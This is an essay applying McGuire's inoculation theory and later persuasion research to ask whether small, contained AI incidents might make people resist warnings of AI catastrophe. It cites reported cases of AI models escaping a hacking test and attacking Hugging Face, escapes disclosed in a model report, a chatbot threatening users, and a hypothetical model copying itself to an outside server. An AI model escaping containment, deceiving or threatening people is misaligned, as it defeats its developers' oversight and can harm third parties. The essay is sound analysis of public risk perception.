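# Could small AI incidents inoculate people against warnings of AI catastrophe?

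## What the inoculation hypothesis says about small AI incidents

Inoculation theory is a social psychology account of how people become able to resist persuasion. The American psychologist William McGuire began developing it in 1961, when most researchers in the field were studying how to make messages more persuasive. The name comes from a comparison with vaccines, which contain a virus too weak to cause the disease but strong enough to prepare the body's defences for the full-strength virus. McGuire thought beliefs might behave similarly. People who hear a weak argument against a belief, together with a reply to it, should give up less of that belief when they later hear a strong argument.

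McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, started from the idea that people tend to avoid arguments against their own beliefs. He compared them to someone who has grown up in a germ-free environment, who feels healthy but has no defence against a first infection. For this reason he experimented on cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people have rarely heard anyone attack them. One was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. ("Inoculation prompting", a method of training AI models in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it later, is unrelated.)

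Inoculation theory suggests the hypothesis that a small AI incident, followed by reassurance, could make people less open to later arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe. Many people who worry about AI instead hope that a "warning shot", an AI event short of catastrophe, will lead people to act against the larger risk.

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe what they call the Lemoine Effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. Afterwards nobody can easily raise the issue again, even once the technology has improved. They write that AI systems have already tried to deceive people and to escape in small, unimpressive ways,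 and that researchers are now "inoculated against concern". They use "inoculated" loosely and give no evidence that the process is the one McGuire studied. To judge whether it could be, we need to identify what corresponds to each part of the vaccine.

### The parts of the analogy

The belief that inoculation would protect is that advanced AI is under control and will stay that way. The weak challenge to this belief is a minor AI incident, meaning a real failure or escape of an AI system that causes limited harm before someone contains it. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the breach as serious but limited in its immediate consequences.

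The refutation is the reassurance that follows the incident, typically that the developer contained and fixed the problem. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* gives a version of this reassurance, noting that an incident one person calls a warning shot is an "easily patched minor bug" to another. The essay's main case is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Microsoft could treat those threats as a fault to patch.

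The strong challenge comes last. It is a catastrophic-risk argument, meaning an argument that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower very many people, perhaps because a system more capable than its developers would resist their attempts to correct it.

AI incidents fit the inoculation model only loosely. McGuire wrote both the objection and the rebuttal in his treatment. A message defending the yearly check-up, for example, would mention the objection that it would swamp medical facilities, then rebut that objection in detail a paragraph later. An AI incident challenges the protected belief only if somebody infers from it that developers cannot control what they build. The reply comes from someone else, often the company responsible, and it may reach a different audience or arrive after people have stopped paying attention. Some people will hear about the incident but not the reassurance,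 so they will face the challenge without the rebuttal that is meant to weaken it.

The theory does not require the protected belief to be true. At the end of his experiment, McGuire told the students that he had prepared the messages for propaganda purposes, without necessarily considering the evidence. One belief he defended was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. Evidence that people have become resistant to warnings about AI therefore does not show whether they should be. If developers will keep advanced systems under control, inoculation would help people hold on to a correct belief despite misleading arguments, but if developers will not, it would make people slower to accept a correct warning.

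### What would count as inoculation

Resistance, in this theory, means a smaller change of belief after a strong challenge than untreated people show. Let D be the fall in the protected belief that the strong argument causes. Then:

inoculation effect = D(untreated) − D(treated)

In the AI case, the treated people learned of both the incident and the reassurance, and the untreated people learned of neither. A positive result means that the treatment made people more resistant to the argument, and zero means that it had no effect on their response.

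A replication of McGuire's first experiment shows how to calculate the inoculation effect. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, in *Sixty Years Later*, measured students' belief in two truisms on a 15-point scale, had them read a strong attack on those truisms some days later, and measured again. Among untreated students, average belief fell from 13.13 to 10.91, a D of 2.22. Among students who had first read a refuted challenge, it fell from 12.91 to 11.51, a D of 1.40 after rounding. The inoculation effect is the difference between the two drops, 0.82 points.

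Before the attack, the inoculated students believed the truisms no more firmly than the untreated ones. Their average was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. A poll of both groups between the two sessions would have shown no sign of protection, because the benefit appeared only once the beliefs were attacked. McGuire had also found that messages giving only reasons in favour of a belief strengthened it the most at the time but protected it the least.

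Opinion polls that track worry about AI after an incident don't show whether the incident inoculated people. Suppose that a week after an incident, and after the company's explanation, fewer people say they are worried. What they heard has directly raised their belief in control, but the poll doesn't measure how far that belief would fall if they then met a good argument against it. Likewise, a rise in worry would not rule out inoculation.

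A small D can mislead too. Suppose someone's belief drops from 13 to 6 after they hear of an incident, and from 6 to 5 after they hear a catastrophic-risk argument. D is only 1, but the belief wasn't protected, because most of it was lost before the argument. This could hardly have happened in the replication, because Fransen and colleagues invited back only students who still scored at least 10 after the first session. A study of AI incidents could not safely copy that rule, because it would exclude people whose belief fell after the incident and did not recover with the reassurance.

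### Other ways to arrive at a calm public

Even if a study reliably showed that people respond less to warnings after small incidents, it would not show that inoculation was the cause, since people can stop responding for other reasons. *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a post about AI risk, has a parable that helps to distinguish these causes. Some shepherds spot a wolf the size of a chihuahua and debate whether to raise the alarm. If they do, villagers who expect a huge wolf may decide that the shepherds are lying and ignore them next time. If the shepherds let the small wolf pass, they may find it easier to ignore a bigger one. For the parable to illustrate inoculation, someone would have to show the villagers the small wolf and explain how the fence stopped it.

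Normalisation is a loss of concern because incidents have become familiar. For example, an AI system's fifth escape from a test environment might get two lines in the news, with no explanation of why it is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares predict something similar in *Will there be warning shots?*, writing that when AI systems try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". Because normalisation involves no refutation, it should leave people bored but without a reply to an argument about catastrophic risk, whereas inoculated people have a reply, or at least practice in looking for one.

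After false alarms, people distrust whoever gave the warning. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcanoes, describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which repeated false alarms make warnings less credible and people less willing to act on them. Credibility suffers most when people take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction and the event doesn't happen. With AI, readers might decide that commentators exaggerated an incident and discount whatever those commentators say next. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) has already made this charge about the July 2026 incident, complaining of "panicked warnings of danger" and arguing that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. If people stay calm out of distrust, a warning from someone who hasn't raised false alarms should still persuade them, whereas inoculation should make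 them resist the argument no matter who makes it.

People may also be calm because they have correctly concluded that the incident was harmless. If an investigation found that a reported "escape" was a test that engineers had set up wrongly, people could reasonably treat it as weak evidence about dangerous AI. Cal Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* argues that the system in the July incident did what its designers had built it to do in a hacking test, and that the real fault was OpenAI's sloppiness. People who accept this argument are responding to a factual claim, and their change of mind is justified if the claim is true and they update no further than the evidence supports. Accepting it gives them no reason to resist a good argument about a different danger.

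This last route is the hardest to tell apart from inoculation, because a statement like "We contained it and fixed it" is both evidence and a refutation. A contained escape is some evidence that containment works and some evidence that AI systems escape. How much it should reassure anyone depends on details that the public often does not have.

The Lemoine effect combines inoculation, false alarms and normalisation. An early alarm that people correctly dismiss is a weak challenge with a refutation, as in inoculation, but it is also a false alarm that could damage the credibility of the person who raised it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe normalisation when they write that companies and governments get used to ignoring a line that AI has crossed.

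Sensitisation, the opposite of inoculation, occurs when an early incident makes people more responsive to later warnings. In the formula, the effect is negative because the treated group's belief falls further than the untreated group's. In the parable, the little wolf bites someone's fingers and the villagers finally accept that wolves are dangerous.

Many people expect AI incidents to make the public take the dangers of AI more seriously. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that some AI security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to create enough public pressure for action. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post, argues that the main obstacle is inattention, and that less harmful events such as the Hugging Face incident can help by getting people to look. There are some signs of this effect. According to *AI scares and changing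 public beliefs*, the early behaviour of Bing's chatbot seemed to persuade some sceptics to take the dangers more seriously. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that members of Congress and fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the July 2026 incident, after officials had largely ignored a series of earlier incidents.

All of this is evidence of direct effects. Like a poll that finds the public reassured, it doesn't show how people would respond to a later warning of catastrophe. A sceptic who changes sides after reading about a chatbot's threats may be no easier to persuade of a catastrophic risk. An official who demands an explanation from OpenAI may want better security at AI companies and think no differently about human extinction.

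### What the hypothesis needs

For a small incident to inoculate people against catastrophic-risk arguments, five things have to hold.

1. The audience holds the protected belief. McGuire's students began with an average belief of 12.44 out of 15, so there was plenty to protect. People who already doubt that AI is under control have much less to lose. Treating them would be what researchers call therapeutic inoculation, which has to work on people who have already caught the disease.

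2. The challenge is weak. It has to be strong enough for people to notice that their belief is open to attack, and too weak to overturn it. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage than the July breach did. An incident like that might simply change people's minds.

3. People hear the refutation and believe it. They must first hear of the incident, which is far from certain. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that Anthropic disclosed escapes by its Claude Mythos model deep inside a 244-page technical document. People who never learned of those escapes received neither the challenge nor the reply. Those who do hear a reassurance may not trust it when it comes from the company that caused the problem.

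4. Protection extends to a different argument. "We fixed the fault" answers a worry about one system on one occasion. A catastrophic-risk argument is usually about much more capable systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that any AI disaster mild enough to serve as a warning will almost necessarily come from a much less capable AI. The later argument would then be a novel counterargument, one that the earlier reassurance never mentioned.

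5. Protection lasts until that argument arrives. McGuire's students read the defence and the attack within a single two-hour session, and in the replication by Fransen and colleagues the gap was two to seven days. Between an AI incident and the moment when someone sits down with a serious case for catastrophic risk, months or years may pass.

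## McGuire's experiments: what a refuted challenge protects against

In the early 1960s McGuire and his colleagues ran a series of experiments on how much hearing an argument refuted protects people against later arguments. They found that it usually protected people against the same argument. Their results for other arguments were less consistent but matter more for AI, because a warning of catastrophe will rarely repeat the argument that a company answered after an incident.

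### Why McGuire chose truisms

McGuire chose truisms because he thought people avoid arguments against their beliefs. In a 1961 companion paper, he called such beliefs "overprotected". The people who hold them have never practised defending them, so they cannot cope when they have to listen to a strong opposing case.

For the same reason, McGuire expected little from a supportive defence, a message that gives only reasons in favour of a belief. A page on the benefits of brushing your teeth states the obvious to someone who has never doubted them. He expected a refutational defence, which states counterarguments to a belief and then refutes them, to mildly shock readers by showing them that the belief is open to attack. That would give them a motive to look for support.

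*The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968) reports that McGuire found his truisms in the field of health after much pretesting. Most of the students he surveyed marked the top of a 15-point scale for claims such as "Mental illness is not contagious".

Foster doubted that these beliefs were as germ-free as McGuire supposed. In a pilot study, psychology undergraduates had five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements. They wrote about as many against truisms, including four of McGuire's, as against more disputed claims. But when McGuire had asked students to defend truisms in writing, about half of those without an outline wrote at most one argument. People may know, or be able to guess, what an opponent would say and still have no answer ready. If so, McGuire's germ-free analogy is too strong, but his point that people lack practice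 in defending truisms still holds.

### The *Sociometry* experiment

McGuire tested these ideas on 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois and reported the results in the journal *Sociometry*. He used four truisms: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, that penicillin has almost always been of great benefit, that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. He told the students he was developing a test of analytic thinking for choosing senior government staff. They had five minutes to read each passage and underline the crucial clause in every paragraph, which kept them reading closely and helped hide the study's purpose.

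Each message had three paragraphs and about 600 words. McGuire opened the refutational defences by calling the belief obviously true. He then named two objections that people occasionally raise and spent a paragraph refuting each. The supportive defences had the same layout, but with two reasons for the belief. In the attacks, he wrote that modern research was beginning to show that the belief was somewhat mistaken, and developed two counterarguments with what looked like factual evidence.

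For each truism, McGuire wrote two refutational defences that answered different objections. One defence of the yearly check-up answered claims that it would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The other answered claims that it would encourage hypochondria and that people with symptoms would put off seeing a doctor until their next check-up. He could therefore attack some students' beliefs with the objections they had just seen refuted, and others' with novel counterarguments, which their defence had not mentioned.

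After the reading, students rated their agreement with four statements about each belief on a scale from 1 to 15. The table gives the average rating for each of the main groups. An attack lowered the average rating of undefended students by 2.50 points, and the last column shows how much of that loss each defence prevented.

| What students read | Average belief | Share of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
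| No message | 12.44 | |
| Attack alone | 9.94 | 0% |
| Refutational defence, then attack with the same arguments | 12.16 | 89% |
| Refutational defence, then attack with novel arguments | 9.96 | 1% |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 10.54 | 24% |
| Both defences, then attack with novel arguments | 11.25 | 52% |

A refutational defence almost cancelled the effect of an attack that used the same arguments, but did nothing against an attack that used different ones. A supportive defence did little by itself, and its 24% was not statistically significant. When students read both defences, a novel attack weakened their belief only about half as much as it otherwise would have. McGuire concluded that the refutation had made students want reasons for their belief and the supportive message had supplied them. The supportive message added no protection against arguments that the students had already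 seen refuted.

The percentages are imprecise because McGuire had only 24 students in each of the two groups that read a refutational defence alone before an attack. The gap between 89% and 1% is still unlikely to be due to chance, because he found the same pattern in groups that read the attack before the defence. In those groups, final belief was 12.31 when the defence answered the arguments in the attack and 9.62 when it answered other arguments.

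McGuire had expected defences to work better after an attack than before it, but found no appreciable difference. This should make us cautious about the word "inoculation". If a rebuttal works as well after an argument as before it, much of its benefit may come from answering that argument. Students who had just read why check-ups would not swamp medical facilities already had a reply when the objection came up, so they did not need to have developed any general resistance.

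Students in this experiment gave their opinions only once, so McGuire could not calculate how far any individual's belief fell. After the novel attack, students who had read a refutational defence ended up almost exactly where the undefended ones did. But a group that read only the defence, with no attack, averaged 11.30, compared with 12.44 for students who read nothing. If we used 11.30 as the starting point, the defended students' belief would seem to have fallen by only 1.34 points instead of 2.50, and the defence would look protective. It would also mean that an attack using the arguments the defence had refuted raised belief from 11.30 to 12.16. The 11.30 is therefore probably partly noise, and the final level of belief is the safer guide for this experiment.

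### Why novel arguments sometimes failed

In an earlier experiment, Demetrios Papageorgis and McGuire (1961) found that refuting some arguments against a belief also protected people against novel ones. They had predicted this "generalized immunization effect", according to the abstract quoted in the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021).

In *Resistance to Persuasion*, Vinson (1978) reports average scores of 13.23 for students who read nothing, 5.73 for those who read only an attack, and 8.70 for those who read a refutation of different arguments a week before the attack. By the same calculation as in the table, the refutation prevented about 40% of the loss. It protected students about as well as a refutation of the arguments used in the attack, with no significant difference.

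McGuire thought the week's delay explained the discrepancy. In the *Sociometry* experiment, students read the attack immediately after the defence. He thought a refuted objection protects a belief against novel arguments only because it prompts the believer to find other support, and people who have never had to defend a belief do this slowly. A student with a week to think might come up with several reasons for having a yearly check-up, but a student who turns straight to the attack has only the two rebuttals just read. This would also explain why adding a supportive defence helped so much, since it gave students reasons they had no time to find.

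McGuire predicted that protection against novel arguments would grow for a while after the refutation and then fade as people lost the motivation to look for support. He tested this in 1962, and Vinson reports that students who had read a refutation of arguments other than those used in the attack resisted the attack better two days later than immediately after reading it. When the refutation covered the same arguments as the attack, protection barely changed over two days but had weakened significantly after a week. The small benefit of a supportive defence disappeared within two days.

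These results support McGuire's explanation but don't settle it. The attack that Papageorgis and McGuire used lowered belief by 7.50 points, three times as much as the attack in the *Sociometry* experiment, so a defence had far more loss to prevent. Vinson reports that in another of McGuire's experiments without a delay, refuting different arguments reduced the attack's effect by 30%. That reduction was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the 1% in the table may be too low even for an immediate attack.

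The students in the one-week experiment may also have resisted the attack because they doubted its arguments, which has little to do with finding support for their own beliefs. Papageorgis and McGuire asked them to rate the credibility of the attack's arguments out of 70. Students who had read no defence averaged 53.69, and those who had seen the same arguments refuted averaged 45.20. Students who had seen different arguments refuted were about as sceptical as those who had seen the same ones refuted. Having read that two objections to a belief were wrong, they seem to have thought less of other objections too. The evidence that they had thought up more arguments of their own was much weaker, showing only a non-significant tendency.

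Someone who learns how developers test and monitor their AI systems has reasons to weigh against a later warning, while someone who has only become sceptical after hearing one alarm about AI debunked may dismiss the next argument without any reason that bears on it. Both would appear resistant in an opinion survey. The second person's scepticism resembles the distrust that follows false alarms, but it extends to the arguments as well as the person making them.

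### The first experiment and its replication

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961), whose experiment began this research, compared refutational and supportive defences. The attack came two days after the defence and used the arguments that had been refuted, so the experiment did not test novel arguments. Vinson reports that belief averaged 12.62 among students who read nothing, 6.64 among those who read only the attack, 7.39 among those who had a supportive defence before the attack, and 10.32 across the four groups that had a refutational defence. Refutation therefore prevented about 62% of the loss caused by the attack alone, and support about 13%.

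Some of those students read a finished defence and others had to write one. Readers of a refutational defence ended at about 11.3 and writers at about 9.3, presumably because many of the writers could think of little to say. If this carries over to AI, people who have to work out for themselves why an incident was harmless will be less well protected than people who hear an explanation.

Before the attack, the supportive defence had looked better. Among students who faced no attack, those who read it scored above 14, higher than those who read a refutational defence. McGuire later called this combination of apparent strength and poor protection the "paper tiger" effect.

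McGuire and Papageorgis reported too few statistics for later researchers to calculate the exact size of the effects. Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 679 students from three Dutch universities. They used two truisms, one of McGuire's about antibiotics and a new one about the importance of investing in education. Each student read refutational defences of both truisms, supportive defences of both, or nothing, and returned two to seven days later to read attacks on the truisms.

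Belief fell by 2.40 points among students who had read supportive defences, 1.40 among those who had read refutational ones, and 2.22 among those who had no treatment. The students who read supportive defences started higher, at 13.38, but the attack removed that extra confidence. They finished at 10.97, almost level with the untreated group's 10.91, so the defences had not really left them worse off.

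About a quarter of the inoculated students' advantage comes from their slightly lower starting point. They finished 0.60 points above the untreated students, which is 27% of what the untreated group lost. The effect is real but much smaller than the one McGuire and Papageorgis found. On a standardised measure, Fransen and colleagues estimated that the advantage of inoculation over no treatment was about half what they estimated for the original study. It was close to the average in a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains.

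The benefit also depended on the topic. On education, belief fell by 1.74 points among inoculated students and by 3.04 among undefended ones. On antibiotics the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fransen and colleagues suggest that their antibiotics messages, taken from the 1961 study, may have seemed out of date to modern students. The attack on antibiotics also did less damage to undefended students, so a defence had less to prevent. A refutational defence clearly beat no defence on only one of two carefully chosen beliefs, so we shouldn't assume it would do so on a subject as different as AI.

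Fransen and colleagues write in their conclusion that inoculation makes beliefs resistant to "all kinds of future attack messages". Their experiment does not support a claim this broad, because they did not compare attacks that used refuted arguments with attacks that used novel ones. They confirmed that a refutational defence can protect a belief better than a supportive one, but their replication does not help resolve McGuire's conflicting results on novel arguments.

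### What "we contained it" refutes

When a company announces that it has contained an escaped model, it is answering an argument like "The system got out, so its developers cannot control what they build."

Someone warning of AI catastrophe can accept that engineers contained this system and will contain the next few, because the claim is that containment will stop working once systems are capable enough. This makes the warning largely a new argument, though it may sound like a stronger version of the refuted challenge, which a refutational defence would protect against best. Whether a small incident inoculates people against the warning therefore depends on how well protection transfers to new arguments.

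Some warnings do repeat the refuted argument. For example, a campaigner might cite the escape as proof that AI is already out of control. A reader who remembers the company's explanation can reply to that, and McGuire's experiments suggest that this reply could be very effective. A contained incident might therefore make people resist its use as evidence, while leaving them as open as before to an argument about more capable systems that doesn't involve it.

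What a company says besides "we contained it" could greatly affect how well people resist the novel part of a warning. A bare report that engineers fixed the fault resembles a refutational defence alone. If the company also explains how it tests models before release, who can shut them down and why it expects these methods to work on more capable systems, it adds a supportive defence. In the *Sociometry* experiment, the combination prevented about half the loss from a novel attack. People might also gather such reasons for themselves in the days after an incident, if McGuire was right about the delay. Most people will have at least a few days between an AI incident and a serious argument about catastrophe, so the one-week experiment resembles their situation better than the *Sociometry* one does.

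Even so, the 40% from that experiment probably overstates how far protection would transfer. McGuire's novel arguments were new objections to the same statement, that everyone should see a doctor once a year. Students who had read that yearly check-ups would not swamp medical facilities then read that check-ups would cause hypochondria. A company's reassurance often defends a narrower belief, such as that a particular model is now secure, while a catastrophic-risk argument challenges a belief about systems that do not exist yet. These experiments did not test whether defending one belief protects a broader one.

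Many people will also have seen the idea that AI could destroy humanity, in a film or a news story, before they hear of any real incident. The closest parallel is McGuire's groups that read the attack first. Their belief did not recover at all when the later refutation dealt with different arguments. If the same holds for AI, news that engineers contained an escape would do little to reassure people already persuaded by an argument about far more capable systems.

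### Beliefs that people already argue about

McGuire warned that these findings might not apply to beliefs people know are controversial. People who hold such a belief already know that others attack it, so they don't need a refuted objection to warn them. McGuire therefore expected supportive defences to work better for controversial beliefs than for truisms. He thought people might avoid refutational defences, because these would remind them how strong the case against their belief was. On this view, if people see whether AI can be controlled as an open dispute, a company might protect their confidence better by giving good reasons for it than by dwelling on an escape and explaining why it was harmless.

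Albert Pryor and Thomas Steinfatt (1978) tested the theory on beliefs that varied in how widely students accepted them. As Vinson describes their results, they could not reproduce McGuire's pattern even for the most widely accepted beliefs, which every type of defence, including the supportive one, protected completely. Pryor suggested that these beliefs were no longer truisms, since students had become familiar with arguments on both sides and did not need a refuted objection to make them pay attention. Vinson's own data on toothbrushing fit this explanation. Only a quarter of responses were at the top of the scale, compared with about three quarters in McGuire's time. By the time of the Dutch replication, none of McGuire's truisms reached the average of 13 out of 15 that Fransen and colleagues required for a truism.

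Pryor and Steinfatt also tested beliefs about which students were nearly neutral, with average ratings between 7 and 9 on the 15-point scale. A supportive defence gave these beliefs no protection. Refuting the same arguments that appeared in the attack protected them both immediately and a week later. Refuting different arguments protected them against an immediate attack, but not against one a week later. This suggests that if people have no firm view about whether AI will stay under control, reassuring them about one incident might make other warnings less persuasive, but only briefly.

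McGuire's students had to read an authoritative-sounding message full of factual claims. He thought it risky to apply the results to attacks that people choose to hear, or that come from friends or an authority who is physically present. People often come across arguments about AI in these ways, when they pick up a book, talk to a colleague or listen to a scientist speak.

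## How resistance forms: threat, counterarguing and certainty

McGuire's experiments gave evidence that a refuted challenge can protect a belief, but weaker evidence of how. He proposed that the challenge unsettles people and the refutation shows them how to answer it. Later researchers divided this explanation into steps and tried to measure each one.

Suppose someone believes that AI developers have their systems under control, then reads that a model has escaped from a test environment. The news creates threat, which in inoculation theory means recognising that one's belief is open to attack. Threat motivates the reader to defend the belief, and the developer's explanation of how it contained the model gives them material to use. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) points out that a refutation also shows people how to argue back. Over the next few days the reader thinks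 of other objections and answers them, which is called counterarguing. When a colleague later makes a serious case that AI could cause a catastrophe, the reader has replies ready.

### Measuring threat and counterarguing

Inoculation messages create threat in two ways. Many open with a forewarning that people will try to change readers' minds and may have strong arguments. The counterarguments that follow give readers a sample of the attack. Compton describes a 2012 experiment in which both parts created threat, but when a message contained both, most of the threat came from the forewarning.

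News of an AI incident, such as a report that engineers contained an escape, usually doesn't include a forewarning that somebody will later try to persuade readers that AI could kill everyone. A columnist who predicts that "doomers" will exploit the story does provide one, but most readers will get only the incident and the explanation, which may create less threat than the messages in these experiments.

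The explanation may even remove what threat there is. McGuire thought a defence should be "threatening rather than reassuring about the belief", whereas a company that explains an incident wants people to stop worrying. If the company succeeds completely, people have no reason to think about the subject again and may be calm without being better prepared for a later argument.

Researchers measure threat with a questionnaire, usually straight after the treatment, but did not do so consistently until the late 1980s. They measure counterarguing by asking people to write down their thoughts after reading an attack, then counting the thoughts that oppose it. *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (Tetlock, 1976) reports this kind of evidence from two experiments on cultural truisms, with 100 people in total. In both, people who had read a refutational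 defence produced more counterarguments to the attack and kept more of their belief.

This fits the theory, but people who already disbelieve an attack may write more objections to it, so the objections could be a result of resistance instead of its cause. Researchers could test this by stopping people from counterarguing and seeing whether they lose their protection. Tetlock tried to distract some participants in the first experiment, but the distraction didn't affect anything measured, including the number of counterarguments. The experiment therefore couldn't show what happens when inoculated people can't argue back.

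### What 54 cases show about the process

The meta-analysis by Banas and Rains combined 54 cases from research on inoculation. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than untreated people by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, so the average inoculated person is more resistant than about two-thirds of untreated people. Inoculation also worked better than supportive messages.

Banas and Rains found less support for the explanation. Resistance did not rise significantly with threat or with involvement (how much an issue matters to someone). People resisted an immediate attack about as well as one that came after a moderate delay, although McGuire had predicted that protection would grow at first.

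Studies may have found no link between threat and resistance because, as Compton suggests, some threat is necessary but more doesn't help. Inoculation messages have generally created some threat, but rarely more than a moderate amount. If nearly all of them create enough, differences in threat will not predict differences in resistance. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient way to explain why researchers did not find the correlation they expected. A better test would use a refutation that creates no threat. If people still became resistant, threat would not be necessary.

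Another reply is that researchers had measured the wrong thing. Banas and Adam Richards (2017) argued that the usual questionnaire, from 1978, measured apprehension, whereas the theory is about the motivation to defend a belief. They wrote a new scale for what they called motivational threat and found that it predicted resistance better than the old one.

In *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, Bessarabova, Banas and colleagues (2024) used the new scale with 319 American and Finnish students. Some students read a one-page essay that warned them about a film and refuted its claims. Others read a page on the history of sushi. All of them then rated statements such as "I want to defend my current attitudes from attack" and watched 30 minutes of the film, which blamed the US government for the attacks of 11 September 2001. The analysis left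 out students who already believed the conspiracy theory.

The essay made students more motivated to defend their views and less favourable towards the film's position. This motivation, called motivational threat, accounted for only a small part of the effect. It lowered support for the film's position by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for the essay's direct effect. The confidence interval for the smaller figure, 0.01 to 0.13, only just excluded zero. More motivated students also reported thinking more carefully, but Bessarabova and colleagues did not find that the essay significantly increased resistance through careful thinking. They note that an earlier study of an anti-vaccination film had mixed results for motivational threat.

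These results make motivation a plausible part of the process, though probably not the main part. The researchers could randomly assign the essay but not motivation, so students who said they wanted to defend their views may have differed from the others in ways that also made them harder to persuade, even after adjusting for initial attitudes. Much of the essay's effect may have come from its answers to the film's claims, which would fit McGuire's finding that refutation works best against the arguments it addresses.

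A poll that asks whether people are worried about AI measures something close to apprehension rather than motivation. Someone can be worried by a model's escape without wanting to defend the belief that developers are in control. To find out whether an incident has started the process that inoculation theory describes, researchers would need to ask about that motivation separately.

### Becoming more certain by resisting

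A refuted challenge might also protect people because of what they conclude from having resisted it. The psychologists Tormala and Petty argue in *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* that people notice when an argument has failed to change their mind. They may infer that their view must be right if they thought the argument was strong, but they learn little from resisting one they thought was weak, because it might have failed even against a mistaken view.

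In their experiments, students read a proposal to require them to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They all read the same text, but some were told that it contained the strongest arguments the university could find, and others that its arguments were weak. They then listed counterarguments. A control group heard about the possible policy but read an unrelated article.

The proposal did not significantly change students' attitudes in either of the first two experiments, but their certainty about those attitudes did change, as the table shows. The last column gives the correlation between students' attitudes and how they intended to vote on the policy, which only the second experiment measured.

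| What students read | Certainty, experiment 1 | Certainty, experiment 2 | Correlation with voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | 5.10 | 4.83 | 0.68 |
| Proposal described as weak | 4.33 | 4.78 | 0.72 |
| Proposal described as strong | 6.16 | 5.39 | 0.89 |

Students who resisted a "strong" proposal were significantly more certain than students in either of the other groups. In the first experiment, the lower score after a "weak" proposal did not differ significantly from the control group's.

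In another experiment, Tormala and Petty gave students a second message about 15 minutes later, with new arguments for the exam. Students who thought they had already resisted a strong message barely changed their attitudes, while those who thought the first message was weak changed theirs as much as the control group did. This is evidence that resisting one argument can protect people against different ones, at least for about 15 minutes. Students had not written more or better counterarguments to the "strong" message than to the "weak" one, so the protection seems to have come from what they concluded about their own view, rather than from better defences, as McGuire would have argued.

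People can also lose certainty by resisting. In a later study, Tormala and Petty had students list counterarguments on a computer, which told some of them, at random, that their counterarguments were strong and others that they were weak. No group changed its attitude to the exam, but students who thought they had argued badly became less certain of it. Their attitudes also became a poorer guide to how many phone calls they would make in support of the policy, with a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.42 among students who thought they had argued well. In further experiments, people who believed they had resisted badly were easier to persuade with another attack. An opinion poll would miss this kind of damage unless it also asked people how sure they were.

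*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* found a limit to the effect.

In this 2023 paper, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read a message against the tests, which the researchers described as either strong or weak. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer then praised them either for refuting the message or for supporting their own opinion. Students praised for refuting the message were more certain of their opinion if the message had been described as strong (an average of 7.00 out of 9) than if it had been described as weak (6.12). Among those praised for supporting their own opinion, the description made no significant difference. A second experiment on another topic had a similar result. Neither experiment had a group that read no message, so we can't tell whether resisting a "strong" message raised certainty or resisting a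 "weak" one lowered it.

If the same is true of AI, people who respond to a seemingly strong challenge by thinking "I can see what is wrong with that argument" may become more confident in their view, while those who just think "AI has been useful so far" may not.

Certainty doesn't always make people harder to persuade. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that it amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. A person with mixed feelings about AI might become more certain that their feelings are mixed, which would do little to help them resist a good argument.

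### How alarming the incident can be

An AI incident can be too strong to inoculate anyone, but it can also be too weak. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, most people will not wonder whether developers can control AI. They will feel no threat, so they will have no reason to prepare a defence.

The research on certainty suggests that people may need to see an incident as a serious test before it makes them more certain that AI is under control. If they think any competent engineer could have fixed the problem, the fix gives them little reason to trust developers with a harder one. A company that plays down an incident as a trivial bug may therefore calm people without making them more certain.

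At the other extreme, an incident alarming enough to overcome people's resistance might leave some of them more certain of the danger than if they had never resisted. Tormala and Petty describe research by Derek Rucker and Petty in which people who tried and failed to resist a very compelling message became more certain of their new attitude than people who had changed their minds to the same degree without trying to resist.

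The useful range between these extremes may be narrow. An incident would have to look serious and the response convincing. If a model copied itself to an outside server and engineers shut it down within minutes, using a system they had built for the purpose, people might reasonably see this as a difficult test that the developer passed. If the engineers instead found the copy by luck three weeks later, people could conclude that the developer had barely coped, even if the model had done no more harm. They might then lose certainty, as the students did when they thought they had argued badly.

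This comparison is imperfect because the students were judging their own arguments, whereas the public would be judging someone else's engineering. Watching a company handle an incident may not give people the same confidence as answering an argument themselves.

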